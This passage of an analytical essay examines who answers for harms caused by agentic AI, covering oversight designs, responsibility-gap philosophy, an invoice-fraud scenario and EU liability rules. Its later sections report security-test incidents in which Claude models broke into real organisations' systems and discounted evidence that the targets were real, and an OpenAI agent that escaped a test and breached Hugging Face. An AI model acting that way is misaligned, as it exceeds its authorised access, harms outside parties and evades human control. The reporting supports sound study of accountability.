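In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which gives voluntary guidance on setting up these checks in advance. Under the framework, organizations should limit the risks before deployment, make humans "meaningfully accountable", add technical controls, and give users the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

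The framework's first step, which matters most for a case like Kiro's, is to restrict what data and tools an agent can reach, and how much it can do alone, before any user gives it a task. The framework then divides responsibility among the leaders who approve an agent's use, the teams that build and secure it, the users, and outside vendors. It also calls for human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. It warns that automation bias can make that approval worthless, so organizations should audit whether their human oversight works.

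This divides the work better than a rule that covers only the user. But the framework is only guidance, and the evidence for the designs that it and other advisers recommend is uneven.

### Oversight designs and what they cost

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends that every AI system have a documented human owner, "not a committee", who answers for its failures. This gives somebody a reason to fix problems such as an outdated wiki before they cause an outage. But a company might give someone the title without the budget or the power to switch the system off. The owner would then be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

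In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people in a simulated flying experiment showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, a finding that RAND cites. Those participants were doing the task themselves, however. Making a distant manager accountable may have much less effect on the person reading the output.

Under graded approval, a company can let an agent read files freely, but require it to ask the user before editing them and to get a second person's approval before deleting live data. This saves people's attention for the requests that matter. However, somebody has to sort the actions in advance, and the sorting can fail, as it did when Grigorev's laptop led the agent to mistake a live system for a disposable one. Anthropic's screening model is similar to this design and has a published error rate,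 but no public trial seems to compare graded approval with asking for approval of every action.

A log of what reviewers saw could show whether those at Deloitte had opened the sources or only read the footnotes, and so help settle which of the firm's two explanations was right. It could also clear a reviewer whose screen never displayed the crucial fact. But logs hold confidential material, cost money to keep and let managers watch their staff closely. A reviewer who expects the log to be used in a lawsuit may also open every source briefly just so that the log records it. Australia's templates require records of AI use, but nobody appears to have tested whether such records reduce errors.

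Reviewing a sample of items properly may be better than glancing at all of them. Suppose a consultancy issues 1,000 reports a year, and 20 contain an invented source. If it picks 50 at random and checks every reference, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad report. Checking nearly 140 would raise that to 95%. Sampling is a good way to learn that a process is broken, but it does little for the individual client. On average, the 50 checks would catch only one of the 20 bad reports, and the other 19 would go out.

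Auditors and factories have long used sampling, and its mathematics is well established, but its use for AI decisions is newer. The plan for Utah's prescribing pilots is to move to sampling after their first stages. Sampling suits work where each error is small or reversible, so it is reasonable for prescribing acne cream but would be reckless for an agent that can delete a hospital's records.

*Limits on volume.* US federal rules already cap one kind of tiring review, the examination of Pap smears for signs of cancer. A person doing this by eye may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. The laboratory must also set a personal limit based on how well that person performs. The research on fading attention doesn't show how many AI-written reports or insurance denials one person can review well in a day, though a company could find out by planting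 errors for reviewers to catch.

Limiting how quickly people review cases means employing more reviewers. The Pap smear rule allows an average of almost five minutes per slide. An insurer that gave its doctors five minutes for each denial, instead of 90 seconds, would need more than three times as many doctors.

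## Whether responsibility gaps remain as systems act with less supervision

A company that doesn't want to pay for careful review can let the software act alone. This spares the overworked reviewer, but it also removes the person whom copilot framing holds responsible. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is then responsible for the harm the software causes.

### Matthias's argument

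The argument that nobody may be left goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He was thinking of machines that go on learning after their owners switch them on, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
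2. When an ordinary machine causes harm, somebody normally meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for the flaw.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, in response to people and places its maker has never seen. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
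4. A human supervisor can't restore control if the machine has better information or works too fast to follow.
5. For some of the harm these machines do, therefore, no person can fairly answer.
6. People are unwilling to give the machines up, so society has to deal with the gap.

In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

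His account of manuals poses a problem for copilot framing. He thinks a manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes how the machine will behave. A warning that Copilot makes mistakes doesn't pass control in this way, because the user can't tell from it which answers will be wrong.

Matthias also considers having an expert check every result, which he calls the trivial solution. He discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He argues that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That goes a bit too far, because software can help one pathologist review more slides. But the more slides the pathologist has to approve, the more the job resembles that of Cigna's doctors.

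The third step needs updating because most language models don't keep learning while people use them. The vendor finishes training the model before release and can test the same version thousands of times. An agent built on such a model is still hard to predict, because an unusual email or web page can change what it does.

The bigger weakness is that Matthias requires too much foresight. He dismisses statistics, such as 97% of lifts running almost perfectly, because they don't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. But a restaurant that knows one in a thousand of its oysters is bad, and serves them anyway, can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. Courts take a similar view when they ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without proper warnings. He treats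 this as a separate point, but it is most of the issue for a vendor deciding whether to release an AI agent.

### Four kinds of gap

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Matthias described only one kind of gap. They list four:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame, for example after a crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
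- A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can't explain their own decisions. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to give the patient the reasons for it.
- A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation from their government, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software that decides who gets benefits.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out.

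The last of these can exist for years before anything goes wrong, as it did at the Chicago Sun-Times, where nobody reviewed supplements from outside the paper.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and companies created responsibility gaps long before machine learning, because many people can each contribute a little to a bad result. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises the same problem for groups of AI agents that reach a result together.

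### Replies to the argument

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap. According to Danaher's (2022) summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that if the harm leads back to a person, that person is responsible. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't something anyone can sensibly blame, he thinks people who demand a culprit are mistaken. Tigard also thinks that some kinds of responsibility might suit some machines.

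This argument is neat, but it mostly settles how to use the word "gap". A family that asks who is to blame for a death may be wrong to expect that someone is, but they still need an explanation and perhaps compensation.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that they matter much. He imagines an engineer whose autonomous vehicle injures bystanders after she sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks. She couldn't have predicted its movements, but she is plainly to blame because she was careless. A gap can therefore arise only if everyone took proper care, so gaps don't give anyone an excuse to be careless. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for harm even when they don't deserve blame.

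This is the most convincing of the replies, but it depends on knowing what proper care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar objection to an earlier comparison between AI and bridges, which sometimes collapse even when their engineers did everything right. Engineers have had a long time to agree on how strong a bridge should be, but there is no comparable agreement on how much testing an agent needs before it pays bills. A vendor can therefore say it did enough, and a victim will struggle to prove otherwise.

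Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with an 80-year-old patient and a 50-year-old patient may have the time and equipment to save only one, and either choice will weigh on her. Handing such choices to a machine could spare people some of that burden, but only if society accepts that nobody will be fully responsible for the result. He says this is only sometimes justified. It might be right for allocating ventilators in a pandemic, but organizations would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary decisions as tragic ones. For example, an insurer that cuts off nursing care to save money has a conflict of interest rather than a moral dilemma.

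Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an account of what happened and can't dismiss it as bad luck. Kiener believes people owe such an account whenever they cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against. After an accident with a driverless lorry, the people who owe one could include the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it and the designers of its alerts. If a dozen people each owe part of the explanation, each can refer the parents to the others.

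### Blame, compensation and the wrong person

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "responsibility gap" for different problems. One is that nobody deserves blame, which can happen even when the victim is compensated. Under Britain's rules for self-driving cars, for instance, an insurer can pay a victim even if nobody was careless.

A compensation gap occurs when the victim goes unpaid, even if everyone knows who was at fault. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* will probably never collect most of the driver's share of the damages. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci don't treat compensation as a separate category, but Danaher mentions a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that does.

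Misplaced blame is a different problem, in which the wrong person answers for the harm, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. It is easy to miss because a company that has fired a reviewer appears to have held someone accountable. Better compensation won't help the reviewer, and a new rule that someone must always take the blame could make things worse.

### A fraudulent invoice at four levels of supervision

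Suppose a bookkeeping firm in Dublin uses a €60-a-month AI agent to pay bills for a bakery company. A fraudster emails an invoice for €24,000 in the name of the bakery's dairy supplier, with new bank details. The agent fails to detect the fraud and pays the invoice, and the money is lost.

The fraudster deserves most of the blame, but the police will probably never find them. The table shows who else could have foreseen or prevented the loss, and who would probably bear it.

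| How the agent works | Who could foresee the loss | Who could prevent it | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It suggests paying, and a bookkeeper makes the transfer | The bookkeeper, since changed bank details are a well-known warning sign | The bookkeeper, by phoning the supplier on its old number | The firm, for its employee's carelessness |
| It asks the bookkeeper before each step | The bookkeeper, and the vendor, which knows that people approve requests out of habit | The bookkeeper, if the request shows that the account has changed; otherwise mainly the vendor | The firm, if the bookkeeper or its procedures were careless |
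| A manager approves a plan on Monday to pay that week's invoices | The manager and the vendor, though neither could know about this invoice | The manager, by telling the agent to stop if bank details change; the vendor, by making that the default | The firm, if the plan was careless; perhaps the vendor, if the agent broke the plan |
| It runs unattended all year | The firm's leaders and the vendor, in general terms | The same people, through payment limits and automatic checks set up in advance | The firm, if its setup was careless; otherwise the bakery |

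Copilot framing is fair in the first row because the bookkeeper had the invoice in front of her and a phone call would have taken two minutes. In the second row, she may have control in name only. If she gets 60 requests a day and one of them reads "Update supplier record?", she can't be expected to guess that the agent is about to replace an account number.

With less supervision, the important decisions come earlier and involve more senior people. When the agent runs unattended, the firm's staff might not see the invoice until the bakery complains. But months before, someone at the firm let the agent change bank details by itself and someone at the vendor decided to allow this, and either choice could be as careless as clicking too quickly.

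They are much harder to prove, though. The bakery would need to know what the vendor had tested, which settings the firm chose and whether either had heard of similar frauds. The firm may also struggle to recover its own loss from the vendor. If the contract limits damages to a year's fees, it can recover at most €720.

Now suppose everyone was careful. The firm's system phoned the supplier to confirm the new account, but the fraudster had taken over the supplier's phone line as well as its email. The bakery would probably bear the loss, and nobody except the fraudster would deserve blame. The same thing could have happened with a careful human clerk, so the agent hasn't created a new responsibility gap.

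A new gap would require more unusual behaviour. For example, the agent might pay a disputed €24,000 bill early because it calculates that this will protect the bakery's credit rating, and the supplier might go bankrupt before returning the money. If the firm had set sensible limits and no reasonable test had produced this behaviour, perhaps it would be unfair to blame anyone. Such a gap tends to close once people hear about it, because the vendor can no longer call the behaviour unforeseeable. A new model could still open another gap by doing something else unexpected.

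Rules written for people can also fail when an agent acts alone. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares the AI policies of six open-source software projects, which accept code from outsiders. Four of the policies make "the contributor" responsible but don't cover submissions with no human contributor. One of the projects, matplotlib, already had a policy covering this case when an agent submitted code, and it rejected the code. Another, SymPy, had no such rule. A contributor proposed one in February 2026, but the project had not adopted it by May.

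### Security tests with no user in command

AI companies' own tests have already produced real cases in which no ordinary user was involved. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person approved the steps.

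At least two companies bore some responsibility for the incidents. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards, which is standard in such tests. According to Anthropic's July report, the first three incidents involved the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the configuration mistake in the outside company's environment, while TechSpot quotes Anthropic calling the incidents a "failure of operational security".

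Anthropic has changed its explanation of the incidents since July, and the change affects who should be held responsible. It originally described them as closer to operational failures, which suggests that whoever set up the network was responsible. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their targets were real, which implicates the company that trained the models.

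Parts of this case fit Matthias's account. Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect behaviour this serious, and it could not find a single root cause in the training. Matthias also predicted that an agent might act where its maker couldn't see it, so the maker would learn of a fault much later. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August.

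But this harm looks preventable. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both behaviours in earlier models, and it believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Keeping a hacking exercise off the real internet is an obvious precaution. A negligence claim against one or both companies would at least be plausible, and Kiener's idea that too many people are answerable fits the case better than Matthias's idea that nobody is.

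Criminal blame is harder to assign. The people running the tests meant to attack a fictional target, so they probably lacked the intent that US hacking law requires. Software can't be the offender either, as the Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity case. So there may be no one to prosecute in these cases, even though a person who did what the models did could be charged.

Anthropic has taken some of the steps Kiener would expect. It says it notified everyone affected, and it gave METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. It also set new requirements for outside testers who run its models without safeguards. It is unclear whether any of the organizations have received compensation.

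### The regulators' response

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information. It had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The OpenAI case involved an agent that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

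*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies by 6 December. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says formal proceedings could begin in December, though the decision may slip into January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

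*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An exercise that was meant to be simulated but accidentally reached real companies is hard to place in either category.

Even a large fine would not close a gap in compensation, because the money would go to the public budget, not to the organizations that the models broke into. Those organizations would have to bring their own claims.

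### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets compensation rules for products marketed from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI that people use online. Liability is strict, and each member state must write the rules into its own law.

The directive deals with Matthias's problem fairly directly. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of behaving unexpectedly remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. A vendor therefore can't use unpredictability by itself as an excuse.

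It also stops vendors from excluding this liability by contract, including through their terms of use, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. A court can presume a defect if the software is too complex for the claimant to prove one without excessive difficulty and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Judges can also order companies to disclose evidence. A careless user may still receive less compensation, so a duty to check would still have some effect.

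However, the directive does little about errors by office copilots. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. The bakery would get nothing, both because it is a company and because it lost only money. A tenant in Lyon who missed a deadline because of Copilot would get nothing either. If an AI agent wiped someone's family photographs, that person could claim, but Alexey Grigorev probably could not claim for his lost course materials, since he used them for work.

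Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may restrict this defence. Where they don't, it could leave victims without compensation in the cases that worried Matthias, when a system does something no test could have revealed.

### Strict liability for whoever runs the system

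A broader rule would make the company that runs an AI system pay for any harm the system causes, even if no one was careless and the product was not defective. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance. Its proposal would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The European Commission instead proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made carelessness easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

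Strict liability would help the bakery a great deal, because the bakery wouldn't need the vendor's test records or the firm's settings. A company that removed its reviewers to save money would also have to pay for the mistakes they would have caught. The RISE Act in the United States would do the opposite, protecting vendors even from some negligence claims.

However, strict liability for AI errors could discourage companies from adopting safer systems. Suppose human clerks pay 20 fraudulent invoices in every million and an AI agent pays five. If courts found the clerks careless in four of their 20 cases, a firm would owe compensation for four frauds with clerks and five with the agent. It would then have a financial reason to keep the clerks, who make four times as many mistakes. Applying strict liability to clerks' mistakes too would solve this, but few people propose that.

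Lawmakers would also have to choose which systems strict liability covers. It has traditionally applied to unusually dangerous things, such as explosives and wild animals. An agent that controls a crane might qualify, but one that summarizes emails doesn't, even though the same model can do both jobs.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against what they call "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules alone will solve the problem. They are right that a payment doesn't explain a decision, but they may underrate how much liability helps prevent errors. A firm that has to pay for every fraudulent invoice will probably check its agent's settings more carefully.

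### Treating the AI's conduct like an employee's

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce confirmed that, under English law, an employer is vicariously liable for a clerk's carelessness but can't be vicariously liable for software. In 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission recommended removing this kind of difference by making a company that uses an autonomous system in the role of a human helper liable for the system's conduct as it would be for the helper's.

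The court would ask whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. A clerk who changed the dairy supplier's account number because of one email, without phoning anyone, would plainly have been careless. The bookkeeping firm would therefore have to repay the bakery, even if it had bought a well-regarded agent and followed the instructions. If the clerk or agent had called the supplier's own phone and the fraudster had answered, the firm would probably owe nothing. This test treats clerks and agents alike, while strict liability that applied only to AI would not.

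Comparing an agent with a human clerk becomes difficult when software fails in ways that people don't. An agent might check an invoice against ten years of records in a second, then pay it twice because of an odd character in the file name. No sensible clerk would do that, so a court could easily call it careless. But if the agent missed a pattern spread across 5,000 invoices, a court might excuse it because no clerk would have noticed, even though a better agent would have. The experts proposed comparing the system with other available technology once machines outperform people. This is sensible, but it brings back the argument over technical standards that the comparison with a clerk was supposed to avoid.

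The rule also makes the deployer bear the cost, even when the vendor caused the mistake. A bookkeeping firm with a €720 damages cap in its contract would have little chance of recovering a €24,000 loss from the vendor.

Companies could apply this rule without calling the software an employee. They would probably do better to avoid that label, given how some managers reviewed the work of an "AI employee" in the document-review experiment.

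### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can pay a victim without anyone deciding who deserves blame. Matthias mentions insurance as one way society already spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Insurers can also reduce the number of accidents, for example by charging a bookkeeping firm less if its AI agent can't change bank details without a phone call.

Liability insurance normally pays only if the policyholder is liable, so it doesn't help when a responsibility gap leaves nobody liable. Britain's rules for self-driving cars avoid this by making the insurer pay the victim first. A similar rule for office software would be much harder to design, because a bad recommendation is often less obvious than a car crash.

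Some insurers are also withdrawing coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that could apply to almost any use of AI. Many fraud policies cover losses that occur when a criminal deceives an employee. If the criminal deceived only an AI agent, the insurer could argue that the policy doesn't apply.

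Insurers have good reason to be nervous, because a fault in one agent can affect every customer at once, while clerks at different firms make different mistakes at different times. If a bad update made the agent accept changed bank details for a weekend, and 1,000 firms each lost €24,000, insurers would face €24 million in claims. They also have little claims history to base their prices on.

Specialist insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, have started selling cover for AI errors. That is encouraging, but the firms most likely to buy it are probably the ones that already take the risk seriously. Compulsory insurance would reach the others, but it would also let insurers decide which agents a business could afford to use. They might refuse to cover a new but safer product because they had no data on it.

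### Legal personhood for AI

The most radical proposal is to make the AI system itself legally liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and by 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. Companies aren't human, but they can own money, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. Similarly, an AI agent could have a duty to pay damages from a fund in its name without having the right to vote or own a house. This might be useful if an agent kept trading after its owner died or disappeared, because victims could still sue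 the agent.

For most agents, however, a company would supply the money for damages and would have good reason to supply as little as possible. If the bookkeeping firm gave its agent a fund of €1,000, the bakery could win its case and still lose €23,000. The firm and the vendor could say that they had never handled the invoice. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI that acted on its own, but legal personhood for agents could restore that defence in a stronger form.

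Punishing the agent wouldn't achieve much either, because its owner could delete it and start an identical copy. In 2024 Utah, which now lets AI renew prescriptions, barred its government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. If the aim is to ensure €24,000 is available for the bakery, lawmakers can require the bookkeeping firm to insure its agent, with the firm remaining the party the bakery can sue.
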